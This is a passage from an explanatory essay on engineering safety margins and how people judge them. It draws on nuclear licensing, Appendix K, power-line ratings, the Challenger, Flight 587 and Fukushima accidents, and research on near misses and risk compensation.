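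By 2006 several plants were seeking smaller imposed margins, since these margins restrict how much material they can store and process. Faster computers were also making it easier to model processes realistically, which often removed some of the conservatism in older models. The NRC noted that because both layers of margin were shrinking, the justification for the imposed margin mattered more for safety than before. A plant that had never recorded how cautious its old models were could lose part of its protection just by improving them.

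The review process also affects how much plant operators learn. An operator that asks for a margin of more than 0.05 can expect a cursory review if it has validated its code acceptably and models its processes cautiously enough. An operator that wants a smaller margin has to study its processes, experiments and code in more detail, while one with room to spare can keep the 0.05 and learn little more. As with the companies that paid for research to overturn EPA's cautious assumptions, knowledge grows where somebody can profit from a smaller margin.

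### Deriving more of the margin from data

Good benchmark experiments do not exist for every process. The NRC's *NMSS-0007*, the file on a safety issue its staff raised in 1998, describes a shortage of such experiments for uranium enriched to 5–20 percent. Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory showed that experiments at 5 percent enrichment could support calculations up to 11 percent if the material contained plenty of hydrogen, as wet material does. There were few experiments with very dry material, and experiments with wetter material could not replace them. Meanwhile, plants were relying more on calculation as they tried to get more out of their facilities.

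Oak Ridge developed TSUNAMI, a set of programs, to measure how similar an experiment is to a plant's process. It calculates how strongly k depends on each item of nuclear data in both systems and combines this with the uncertainty in the data to produce a coefficient that works like a correlation. A value of 1 means that the same errors in the data would affect both systems in the same way, so the code's known bias on the experiment should also apply to the process. In ISG-10 the NRC regarded 0.95 or more as very high similarity and did not accept anything under 0.90 as proof of high similarity. It called these thresholds tentative and told reviewers not to treat TSUNAMI as a black box.

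Whisper, a program that works with another widely used code, MCNP, goes further and calculates a limit. It gives the most similar experiments the most weight, then estimates the worst bias the process is likely to have, whereas older methods estimate the most likely bias. It also calculates a separate allowance for errors in the nuclear data. Kiedrowski, Brown and colleagues, who developed Whisper, found that its allowance for bias and bias uncertainty was usually similar to or more cautious than that of a traditional method that needs normally distributed data. The allowance was less cautious than that of a method that only ranks the experimental results.

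Whisper replaces part of the imposed margin with a calculated one. Its formula also includes a term for undetected software errors, which Kiedrowski suggested setting at 0.005, and it still ends with a term for an administrative margin.

*A Comparison of Sensitivity/Uncertainty-Based Upper Subcritical Limit Estimates*, by Perfetti, Busch and colleagues, compares three such methods on an example from a US standard, an array of five-gallon buckets of uranium waste. The buckets are normally dry, but water might get in. The first method is Whisper. The second, USLSTATS, plots the code's error against each experiment's similarity to the buckets and extends the trend to perfect similarity. The third, TSURFER, adjusts the nuclear data within their uncertainties until the code matches the experiments as closely as possible, then calculates how far this shifts k for the buckets. To make the comparison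 fairer, the paper leaves out the administrative margin and Whisper's 0.005 allowance for software errors.

| Method | Limit for dry buckets | Limit for wet buckets |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 0.9759 | 0.9800 |
| USLSTATS | 0.9822 | 0.9829 |
| TSURFER, with the uncertainty left after adjusting the data | 0.9939 | 0.9953 |
| TSURFER, with the original uncertainty | 0.9777 | 0.9657 |

For the wet buckets, the Whisper and USLSTATS limits differ by only 0.003. TSURFER gives either the most lenient limit or the strictest, depending on whether one accepts that adjusting the data has removed 80 to 90 percent of the uncertainty. Its two limits are 0.03 apart, which is more than the smallest imposed margin the NRC allows. All of these limits come from data and each has a statistical argument behind it, but Perfetti and colleagues could not say which method was the most accurate.

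The buckets have a calculated k of about 0.38 when dry and 0.87 when wet, so they would pass under every method even after subtracting another 0.05 from the limit. The choice of method matters for operators who want to run a plant close to its limit, and they also have the most to gain from choosing a lenient one.

A fairer test compares each method's prediction with a known answer. Perfetti and Rearden (2019) did this with critical experiments whose bias was known and with a blind benchmark study. They also varied the settings and the available experiments to see how stable the estimates were. They noted that licensing work had typically not used methods like TSURFER, and explored a way to address doubts about the reliability of such methods.

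### Reactor accidents and the margin that owners spent

Reactor owners also have to calculate what would happen if a large pipe broke and the core lost its cooling water. Under US rules, the calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel must not exceed 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Appendix K of the federal reactor regulations, which dates from the 1970s, prescribes cautious assumptions for the calculation. For example, owners must assume that the fuel gives off 20 percent more heat after shutdown than a 1971 standard predicted. The resulting temperature is meant to be too high, but owners can't tell from the calculation by how much, or how likely the true temperature is to exceed it.

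Since 1988, owners have been allowed to use a realistic model instead if they quantify its uncertainty and show a high probability that the temperature will stay within the limit. Engineers call this "best estimate plus uncertainty", and some do it by calculating a tolerance limit from 59 runs of the model.

Suppose, using invented temperatures, that Appendix K gives 2,150 degrees for a certain pipe break and the realistic method gives an upper bound of 1,750 with 95 percent confidence. The margin to the legal limit appears to grow from 50 degrees to 450, although nothing in the reactor has changed. The extra 400 degrees were already there in Appendix K's conservative assumptions. The owner can now leave them unused or apply to run the reactor at higher power.

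Plant owners can use one of the margins in Appendix K to raise a reactor's licensed power. The original rule required owners to assume that the reactor had been running at 102 percent of its licensed power, because instruments might read up to 2 percent too low. In 2000 the NRC changed the rule so that owners with more accurate instruments could use a smaller allowance. Under the original rule, a reactor licensed for 1,000 megawatts of heat had to pass the accident calculation at 1,020. If its owner can show that the power measurement is accurate to within 0.3 percent, the same calculation supports a licence for about 1,017 megawatts. Many US plants have raised their power in this way.

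The owner has replaced the uncertainty assumed in the rule with a measured one, and has used nearly all of the difference to generate more electricity. Protection against the accident in the calculation is about the same as before. But the reactor now normally runs hotter and will contain slightly more heat in any accident, including those nobody has analysed. Knowing the margin better can therefore come with a slightly higher residual risk.

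The regulations also require an owner that finds an error in its accident model, or changes the model, to estimate the effect on the calculated temperature and report it to the NRC. The owner adds up the sizes of these effects, whether they raise or lower the temperature, so that one error cannot offset another. If the total exceeds 50 degrees, it counts as significant and the owner has to report it within 30 days.

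### Radiation doses that workers wear on their chests

Radiation workers carry dosimeters, so their employers can measure how close each worker is to the limit without using a model. The US legal limit for an adult worker is 5 rem a year. The Department of Energy has long used an administrative level of 2 rem at its own sites, and site managers often set lower ones. These levels are imposed margins. In recent years, workers with a measurable dose at US power reactors have averaged about 0.1 rem a year, a fiftieth of the legal limit.

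Such a stack leaves very little unknown. A manager can look up how many workers came near 2 rem and see whether the administrative level made any difference. If that level had been set at 3 rem, the records would show whether doses went up.

No one can tell from the records how much harm the doses do. The effect of small radiation doses is too slight to measure reliably, so regulators commonly assume, as they do for toxic chemicals, that cancer risk rises linearly with dose.

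The assumption that every dose carries some risk also supports a rule with no fixed number. Besides obeying the legal limit, employers have had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. Avoiding doses that are easy to avoid makes sense if the assumption is true, but the effort is wasted if small doses are harmless.

The US government has begun to dismantle this rule. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the straight-line assumption as part of a general revision of its rules, with final versions due by November 2026. In January 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told his department to drop ALARA from its own rules. Critics of ALARA say it raises costs without a proven benefit to health, while its defenders say the lack of proof at low doses is a reason for caution. If employers keep measuring and publishing doses, the records can show whether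 doses rise once employers no longer have to keep reducing them, but they cannot settle this dispute.

### Power lines that change with the weather

Current heats a power line. If the line gets too hot, it sags or suffers damage, so its owner sets a maximum current, called the line's rating. Many owners used one rating for a whole season or year, based on cautious assumptions about the weather. In December 2021, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued Order 881, which required them to adjust ratings hour by hour to the forecast air temperature for power that will flow within the next ten days.

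A simplified calculation shows why. Current heats a line in proportion to the square of the current, and the line loses heat to the air in proportion to the temperature difference between them. Ignoring sunshine and radiated heat, the safe current is therefore proportional to the square root of that difference. Suppose a line may reach 100 degrees Celsius, and its owner has set a fixed rating of 1,000 amps on the assumption that the air is at 40 degrees. When the air is at 10 degrees, the line can safely carry about 1,225 amps, so the fixed rating leaves almost a fifth of its capacity unused. At 45 degrees, the safe current is only about 957 amps, and an operator who loads the line to its fixed rating will overheat it.

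The owner chose 40 degrees as a cautious figure, and on most days it is one. But the margin is largest in cold weather and disappears in extreme heat, when air conditioning raises demand and the line is needed most. FERC also gave this as a reason for the order, since fixed ratings can overstate as well as understate what a line can carry. An operator can't tell from the fixed number which hours are dangerous.

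A rating adjusted for temperature still assumes a wind speed. Wind also cools a line, but Order 881 does not require owners to measure it. Suppose the air is at 25 degrees, which gives an adjusted rating of about 1,118 amps, but the wind blows at half the assumed speed. The line then loses roughly 30 percent less heat, and its safe current falls to about 940 amps. Both the adjusted rating and the old fixed one are too high, the adjusted one by more. To detect this, the owner needs instruments that measure the wind or the line's temperature or sag.

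## What accident investigations show

A licence records the safety margin a system was supposed to have. After an accident, investigators can measure the margin it actually had and ask the people involved what they thought the margin protected them from.

### A seal with a "safety factor of three"

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Rubber rings about a quarter of an inch thick sealed the boosters' joints, and on several earlier flights gas had reached the rings and eaten into them.

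NASA officials had to decide whether gas erosion of the seal's rings made the next flight unsafe. A year before, gas had eroded one ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so the officials concluded that the seal had "a safety factor of three".

The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, called this a strange use of the term "safety factor". If a new bridge takes its expected load and a crack runs a third of the way through one of its beams, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all. The booster's designers had not intended the rings to erode either, but the officials had calculated their factor from the damage on one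 past flight. Erosion varied between flights and between joints, and since nobody understood why, nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next launch.

NASA had a formula for predicting erosion, but it was fitted to widely scattered data. Some points lay at twice the fitted curve, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising. That alone cuts the supposed factor of three to 1.5. In April 1985, three months after the flight that produced the figure of a third, gas eroded more than a full radius into a ring in a different type of joint near the booster's nozzle, and only the backup ring held.

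The experiment also tested only one way a seal could fail, which was erosion. Gas had sometimes blown past rings that had eroded only partly or not at all. The commission concluded that the joint was too sensitive to several conditions, including cold, which makes rubber slow to spring back into a gap. Challenger took off on a freezing morning, and cutting a ring with a blade could not show how the ring would behave in the cold.

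NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The official responsible for range safety had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a more reasonable figure for mature designs, and that special care might bring it slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

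Some engineers were less pessimistic than others about the shuttle's three main engines. Those at the manufacturer estimated a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100. Managers again claimed 1 in 100,000.

The shuttle's flight record was too short to establish its failure rate. Challenger's last flight was the programme's 25th, and 24 flights without a loss are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the true rate was 1 in 100, NASA had a 79 percent chance of completing those 24 flights safely. The managers' confidence probably came more from this record than from the factor of three, but the factor made the fault easier to accept by making something unexplained look like a measured safety margin.

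### The engines that worked

The main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, but Feynman examined them anyway to find out whether NASA had been more careful with parts that had not failed.

NASA seems to have begun with a rule used in civil aviation. The rule allowed an engine to run for a given time only if two sample engines had each run for twice that time without failing. NASA later applied the rule to individual parts, such as the turbine blades in the engine's fuel pumps. Inspectors found the earliest cracks in these blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA then set the limit at 1,375 seconds, which reduced the safety factor from two to one.

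The reply to objections was that the limit was cautious, because one pump had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks and half of that is 1,900. But two other pumps that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. The cracks found at 1,375 seconds could have formed earlier, since the last inspection to find no cracks was at 1,100 seconds. Later tests produced cracks at 1,150 seconds, so a real factor of two would have limited the blades to about 575 seconds.

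NASA stopped counting a cracked blade as a failure and counted only a broken one, so by its definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman conceded that this might be acceptable, since three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades and none had broken, but he doubted that anyone knew cracks would always grow so slowly. A redesigned blade had not cracked by the time he wrote. The shuttle's main engines never destroyed a vehicle in 135 missions, although NASA had relaxed its standards for them much as it had for the boosters, which did cause a disaster.

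### A speed that protected less than pilots thought

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, flew into the wake of another jet shortly after leaving New York. The first officer pushed the rudder pedals alternately left and right, moving the rudder five times in about seven seconds. The tail fin broke off and the plane crashed, killing all 260 people on board and five on the ground.

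Airliner designers start from the limit load, the greatest load they expect the aircraft to experience in service. An engineer from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) testified that an aircraft should experience it once in its lifetime. US rules require the structure to bear 1.5 times this load, called the ultimate load, for three seconds without failing. The aircraft should never experience the ultimate load in flight. Airbus had also measured the actual margin in 1986, when it loaded a fin of the same structure in a laboratory until it broke at about twice the limit load.

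The fin on flight 587 was stronger than the rules required. It failed at between 1.83 and 2.14 times the limit load, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004). Investigators then tested three more of the fittings that hold such fins to the fuselage, and these also broke at about twice the limit load.

Every airliner has a manoeuvring speed, which engineers calculate for one full movement of one control. Flight 587 was below that speed. An American Airlines manager told investigators that most of the airline's pilots believed the aircraft was then safe from structural damage, even if they pushed the rudder fully one way and then the other. The calculation does not cover such reversals. In the rudder calculation, the pilot pushes a pedal and holds it while the nose swings sideways, goes about 50 to 60 percent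 past its final angle and settles back to it. Only then does the pilot release the pedal. A pilot who reverses the rudder while the nose is at its furthest point adds the force of the rudder to the force of the sideways airflow. Further reversals in rhythm with the swing make it larger.

Official documents had encouraged the belief that full control movements are always safe below the manoeuvring speed. Federal rules required manufacturers to tell pilots to make full rudder movements only below that speed, which is correct but can seem to imply that any such movement is safe there. The FAA's handbook for pilots went further, stating that "any combination of flight control usage" should be safe below that speed. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004) asked the FAA to correct all its rules and guidance to state that flying below the manoeuvring speed does not protect an aircraft against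 repeated full movements of one control, or full movements of several controls at once. The FAA rewrote the required statement in 2010, and since 2022 its rules have required new airliner designs to withstand rapid reversals of the rudder.

The misunderstanding was widespread, but nobody has shown that it caused the crash. According to the NTSB, the main influences on the first officer's use of the rudder were his habit of reacting strongly to wakes, his training, and the sensitivity of the controls. On a flight in 1997, he had responded to a wake with the same rapid full movements and told his captain that the airline's training course called for them.

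The fin's extra strength had also hidden earlier warnings. A pilot for the German airline Interflug in 1991 and another American Airlines crew in 1997 loaded the fins of similar aircraft to about 1.55 and 1.53 times the limit load, and both fins held. In June 1997 Airbus suspected that the American Airlines fin might have reached its ultimate load and asked for thorough inspections, which found no damage to it. After flight 587 crashed, inspectors checked that fin again and found that layers of the material had separated at one of the main fittings, in a spot normally out of sight. If the damage dated from 1997, the aircraft had carried it for nearly five years. A weaker fin might have failed on one of these flights. The industry would then have learned of the problem sooner, but the aircraft would have been lost.

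### Two power stations and one tsunami

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami towards two nuclear plants, TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi and Tohoku Electric's Onagawa. The heights below are approximate.

| | Fukushima Daiichi | Onagawa |
|---|---|---|
| Tsunami in the original design | 3.1 m | 3 m |
| Operator's last estimate before 2011 | 6.1 m | 13.6 m |
| Height of the main site | 10 m | 14.8 m |
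| Tsunami in 2011 | 14–15 m | 13 m |

At Fukushima Daiichi the tsunami flooded the backup generators and electrical rooms, many of them in basements. Three reactors lost their cooling and melted down. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake, but its main buildings stayed above the water and its reactors shut down safely.

When Tohoku Electric chose the height of the Onagawa site, it expected a tsunami of about 3 metres. Colleagues later credited the engineer Yanosuke Hirai, who had in mind a great tsunami in 869, with insisting on a site height of nearly 15 metres. The extra 12 metres were an imposed margin, and without most of them the sea would have flooded the plant. By 2002 the company had raised its estimate of the tsunami height, which reduced the margin to little more than a metre. The 2011 earthquake then lowered the coast by about a metre, so the water stopped roughly 80 centimetres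 below the site. Some water still entered one reactor building through an opening connected to the sea and disabled part of its backup power. The plant also still had one of its five outside power lines.

At Fukushima Daiichi, TEPCO's final estimate put the highest expected tsunami wave about 4 metres below the main site. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a type of earthquake government seismologists considered possible could send water as high as 15.7 metres. Managers regarded the scenario as hypothetical and asked an engineering society to study it further. TEPCO gave the figure to the regulator four days before the tsunami. The apparent 4-metre margin may have made it easier to delay, but the company had a calculation showing that the margin might not exist.

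A wall built to a height based on newer data could also protect a plant. At Tokai, further south, the operator raised the wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres after the local government published a new tsunami estimate. The wave there reached about 5.4 metres.

### Measuring the distance to the cliff edge

Water 9 metres high at Fukushima Daiichi would have flooded the pumps on the shore, but not the electrical rooms behind them. The actual water rose a few metres higher and disabled almost everything. Nuclear engineers use the term "cliff edge" for a point where a small further change makes the damage far worse.

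After the accident, European regulators asked plant owners to find out how close their plants were to cliff edges. In these "stress tests", owners assumed earthquakes and floods larger than the plants were designed for, and worked out how large they would have to be to damage the fuel. They also assumed that a plant lost its outside power, then its backup generators, and then its remaining sources of electricity or cooling water, however unlikely that was. For each step they calculated how long the staff would have before the fuel overheated.

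The results were safety margins, measured in metres, strength of shaking or hours. In 2012 the European Commission reported that operators at four reactors in two countries would have less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or cooling. A manager can act on that figure, for example by buying a mobile generator, without knowing how likely the loss is. The figure does not measure the residual risk, which also depends on how often such losses happen.

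The regulators who reviewed the tests found that countries had used different methods and that some had struggled to say how much margin their plants had beyond the design. They asked for common guidance. A plant may have met its design requirements for decades without anyone calculating what would happen in conditions slightly worse than those requirements cover.

### Drifting towards a boundary

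The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records of the Challenger decision and argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules. Each time an O-ring came back damaged, engineers analysed the damage, found reasons to tolerate it and recorded it as an acceptable risk. The next review started from that decision, so it took worse damage to cause alarm. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

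The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave a more general account in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). In his model, people can vary how they work within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation runs out of money, the workload becomes too heavy, or an accident happens. Managers press for lower costs and workers look for easier methods, so the work drifts towards the accident boundary. People notice when they are approaching the other two boundaries, but often cannot see this one. Layers of protection can make it even harder to see, because someone can breach one layer without any visible effect.

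Rasmussen expected such pressure to wear away wide margins unpredictably. He thought it could be safer to work close to a boundary that people can see and have learned to handle. A crane crew would be following his advice if it practised with test weights near the rated limit rather than relying only on the manager's 8-tonne cap.

Both accounts fit Challenger, but Vaughan developed hers from that case, so it is a weak test of her account. Columbia, the shuttle that broke up in 2003 after foam from its fuel tank punctured a wing, is a fairer test because it came later. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett observe in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that engineers knew before both accidents that the part in question could fail. The engineers had underestimated the danger, largely because earlier flights had succeeded and NASA had not tested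 its models well enough. The turbine blades also fit Rasmussen's model, since NASA was planning to run the engines at higher power to carry heavier payloads.

Flight 587 fits the pattern of gradual drift less well. The first officer and other pilots had learned something false about a limit. As far as anyone knows, he had not grown bolder through a series of successful flights. At Fukushima Daiichi, estimates of the tsunami rose as knowledge improved, while the site stayed at the same height. The plant was closer to the boundary than its designers had thought, but it had not drifted there. Watching for gradual changes in how people work would probably not have exposed either problem.

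### Hindsight and the cases nobody investigates

Because investigators start from failures, their reports cannot show how often a misjudged margin leads to an accident. Knowing the outcome also makes the decisive warning stand out from the others people faced at the time. Psychologists have used experiments on near misses to study judgements about margins without relying on disasters.

This objection applies less to some of the evidence. TEPCO's calculation of 15.7 metres and Airbus's suspicions about the 1997 flight both came before the disasters. Benjamin and colleagues list two estimates of the shuttle's risk from before Challenger. In 1982 one company relied on engineering judgement and put the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. In 1983 another company made more use of failure data and put it at about 1 in 35. The Onagawa and main engine cases did not end in disaster, and the engines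 show that weakening a margin does not make an accident certain.

The evidence on flight 587 also includes figures for whole fleets. By February 2004, the two related Airbus models had exceeded the limit load on the fin seven times in about 16 million flight hours, and pilots had used the rudder pedals in six of them. The newer A320 had no such event in nearly 33 million hours. These figures support the NTSB's concern about the rudder controls better than one crash could, although seven events are still few.

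### An allowance for unknown risks

In work funded by NASA, Benjamin and colleagues used past underestimates of risk to work out how much to allow for dangers that analysts have missed. They started from probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts list the ways a system can fail and add up the probabilities. This method leaves out failures that nobody has thought of and understates the risk from those that people misjudge. The researchers compared the risk that analysts could have calculated at the time with the risk as it looks now.

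NASA analysts had already estimated the risk of each past shuttle launch, using a modern model that included the lessons of both accidents. They put the risk on the first flight at about 1 in 12. At that rate, NASA would have had about a one-in-eight chance of flying 24 missions without a loss. Benjamin and colleagues then removed the lessons of the accidents to estimate what a detailed assessment would have found at the time. Just before Challenger's last flight, the full risk was about five times that estimate. A decade later, it was still about three times what an assessment would have found then.

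They looked for the same pattern in other systems. Across the launch vehicles in their data, 28 percent of the first five launches failed, compared with 7 percent of all launches. For nuclear power, they counted three core-melt accidents in 15,080 reactor-years. That is about 1 in 5,000, or about four times the rate of 1 in 20,000 that a US study had predicted in 1975. They counted Fukushima as one accident, and counting its three melted reactors separately would raise the ratio to between 6 and 7. The comparison is rough because the study covered American reactors and the accidents happened worldwide.

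The table gives their suggested ratios of unknown and underestimated risk to known risk for a system that is about to enter service.

| Ratio | Conditions | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 operations of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk levelled off | Shuttle and three launcher families after 125 flights |
| About 1 | Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, open management | Delta rocket |
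| About 2 | New technology and significant time pressure, but safety first and open management | Shuttle, if it had flown from the start with the changes made after Columbia |
| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety, hierarchical management | Shuttle as it was |
| Up to 9 | Technology well beyond past experience, extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule, very hierarchical management | Early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets |

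Suppose an agency will accept at most a 1 in 100 chance of losing a new spacecraft on its first flight. If the unknown risk is four times the calculated risk, the total is five times the calculated risk, so the calculated risk must be no higher than 1 in 500. The agency can reduce the allowance for unknown risk as it gains experience. In the launch data, the total risk roughly halved after 40 flights because engineers corrected each fault after it appeared.

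The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had said that the risk left by undiscovered errors in fuel-plant calculations generally cannot be quantified. Benjamin and colleagues estimate the combined effect of such errors in comparable systems, though not the risk from any particular error. Their estimate gives an otherwise arbitrary margin some basis in data, but its reliability depends on how closely a new system resembles the old ones, most of which were rockets.

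The figures are also less certain than they look in the table. For three launcher families, the estimate of early risk came from the first ten failures, and other researchers using different methods had obtained significantly higher and lower values. The paper's own analysis of the Delta rocket found almost no unknown risk at its first flight, which would support a ratio near 0 instead of 1. And the ratios include only dangers that eventually became known.

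Choosing a row also requires an agency to judge its own management. The requirement of 125 flights would have kept NASA from treating 24 safe flights as proof in 1986. But managers who sincerely believe they put safety first may choose a ratio of 2 where an outsider would choose 4. They could then approve the spacecraft at a calculated risk of 1 in 300.

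## What experiments and field studies of behaviour show

Experimenters, unlike accident investigators, can put two groups in the same danger, give only one a reason to feel protected, and compare what each group believes and does. They need to measure belief and behaviour separately, because a crew that works closer to its limit may have misjudged the risk, or may have judged it correctly and accepted more of it.

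### Lucky escapes

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by chance did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a fictional project manager. Pressed for time, the manager had skipped a peer review and had not investigated a possible design flaw before launching an uncrewed spacecraft. Some participants read that the mission went well, some that the flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft survived because of the position of the sun, and the rest that the spacecraft was lost.

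The manager had made the same decisions in every version, but participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the one who lost the spacecraft. Before the Challenger accident, NASA similarly treated flights with eroded seals much like successes.

These ratings were judgements of a person, so Dillon and Tinsley also ran experiments in which participants made risky choices themselves. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive. Both groups received the same failure data, but one also received a paragraph about earlier near misses. The forecast gave a 95 percent chance of a severe sandstorm, which would have a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels. Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen reported in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011) that about three-quarters of the participants who knew the rover had survived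 earlier storms drove on, compared with 13 percent of the others.

Participants could reasonably have become somewhat more confident if they doubted the 40 percent figure. Suppose someone thinks the true chance of wheel failure is equally likely to be 40 or 10 percent, which averages 25 percent. The rover would survive three storms with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, if the chance is 40 percent, and 0.9³, or 0.729, if it is 10 percent. After three safe crossings, 10 percent is more than three times as likely as 40 percent, and the average falls to about 17 percent.

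Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation but concluded that people who hear about near misses feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If they are right, a supervisor can't check whether a crew still respects a hazard by asking the crew to estimate the failure rate. The crew may give the same number as before and still take more risk. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, links such choices to base-rate neglect, giving too little weight to how often something generally fails and too much to the details of the particular case.

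### Escapes that look like warnings

The same researchers found a similar effect with natural hazards. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) compared people who had experienced a near miss in the study with people who had not. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, those with a near miss chose less flood insurance, with some choosing none, and were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane. The participants included experts in risk analysis and natural disasters as well as members of the public. The study measured both perceived risk and choices, but the choices were hypothetical.

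The effect can reverse if people see how close the disaster came. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested this with decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. Participants who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the later danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to protect themselves.

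Researchers call these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. In a crane log, "9.5 tonnes lifted, no damage" describes a resilient near miss, while "9.5 tonnes lifted, ground sank under one support" describes the same lift as a vulnerable one. In *Close encounters*, Dillon attributes the difference to how dangerous the event seems to people, and does not think they change their estimate of its likelihood.

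Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022), in *The day after the disaster*, found that people became slightly more cautious after near misses. They combined seven experiments in which a total of 841 undergraduates played a computer game, choosing a house in one of three villages on each of 400 rounds. One village was safe. In another, disasters struck on 1 round in 100 and damaged 90 percent of the houses. In the third, they struck on 1 round in 10 and damaged 9 percent. A house in either risky village had a 0.9 percent chance of damage per round. Players could see the figures for frequency and scale throughout.

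The table shows, in percentage points, how much the share of players who moved house rose immediately after a disaster. Players gave up a few game points to move.

| Where the disaster struck | Rare, large disasters | Frequent, small disasters |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own house | 53 | 45 |
| Other houses in the player's village | 14 | 8 |
| Another village | No significant change | No significant change |

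The near-miss effects were about 0.3 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider small. The map showed players the damaged houses next to their own as black squares, so these near misses resembled the vulnerable kind. This may be why the result differs from the Mars rover experiment, where participants only read about past successes. Liang and colleagues measured movement and did not ask players how likely they thought another disaster was. Some players may have been trying to guess when the next one would come.

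A brief scare also does not necessarily make people more cautious over time. Newell, Rakow and colleagues, who ran two of the seven experiments, reported in *Rare disaster information can increase risk-taking* (2016) that players took more risk overall when they also learned about disasters that had missed them. Disasters are rare, so players mostly learned that nothing had happened.

Knowing the odds did not make players avoid the risk either. In half the rounds, the risky villages paid 25 percent less on average than the safe one, but players chose them 48 percent of the time.

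Hurricane Dorian approached Florida in 2019 but stayed offshore, which made it a real near miss. Interviewers telephoned 871 residents of areas that could flood as the hurricane approached, and 255 of them answered a second survey several months later. In *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2023) found that average worry about flooding had dropped from 2.6 to 2.4 on their scale, a small but statistically significant change. Residents' estimates of the yearly probability of a flood did not change significantly.

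This is consistent with Dillon and Tinsley's view that feelings can change while the estimated probability stays the same. But people naturally worry less once a hurricane has gone, and the survey had no comparison group that Dorian had never threatened. It also measured only beliefs and attitudes, so it can't show whether residents prepared less for the next storm.

### Better brakes and riskier driving

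Drivers with anti-lock brakes know about the extra protection beforehand, whereas people know about a near miss only after it happens. The brakes stop the wheels from locking during hard braking, so the driver can still steer. According to the theory of risk homeostasis, people accept a certain level of risk and adjust their behaviour to stay near it. Drivers with better brakes would then drive less carefully until their risk was back where it started. In a milder version, risk compensation, drivers give up some, but not necessarily all, of the added safety.

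Aschenbrenner and Biehl, in *Improved safety through improved technical measures* (1994), report a study in Munich that randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with and without anti-lock brakes. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. An analysis of earlier crashes had predicted that fitting the brakes to every car in Germany would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent. In Munich, the two groups of taxis had about the same overall crash rate, though they had different types of crashes. (Another account of the research says the cars with anti-lock brakes had rather more accidents.)

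Aschenbrenner and Biehl studied drivers' attitudes as well as their driving, and identified six ways in which drivers compensated. These included paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how well the brakes protected them under certain conditions. Because drivers were assigned cars at random, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of people who chose their own cars.

If engineers expect a device to reduce crashes by a share E when nobody changes their behaviour, and crashes actually fall by A, then the offset is:

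offset = 1 − A/E

An offset of 0 means that the device reduced crashes by as much as the engineers expected, 1 means that it did not reduce them at all, and anything above 1 means that crashes increased. If the engineers expected a 12 percent reduction and the actual reduction was 6 percent, the offset is 0.5. The offset does not show why the benefit was smaller than expected. Drivers may have become careless, or the engineers may have overestimated what the device could do on real roads.

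The British transport research organisation TRL found evidence for the second explanation. Among drivers of cars with anti-lock brakes, accidents increased for older men and for women. TRL suggested that something about the brakes kept many drivers from benefiting, even those who knew about the system. Younger men may have been physically better able to operate them. Drivers who can't use the brakes properly gain little from them, even if they take no extra risk.

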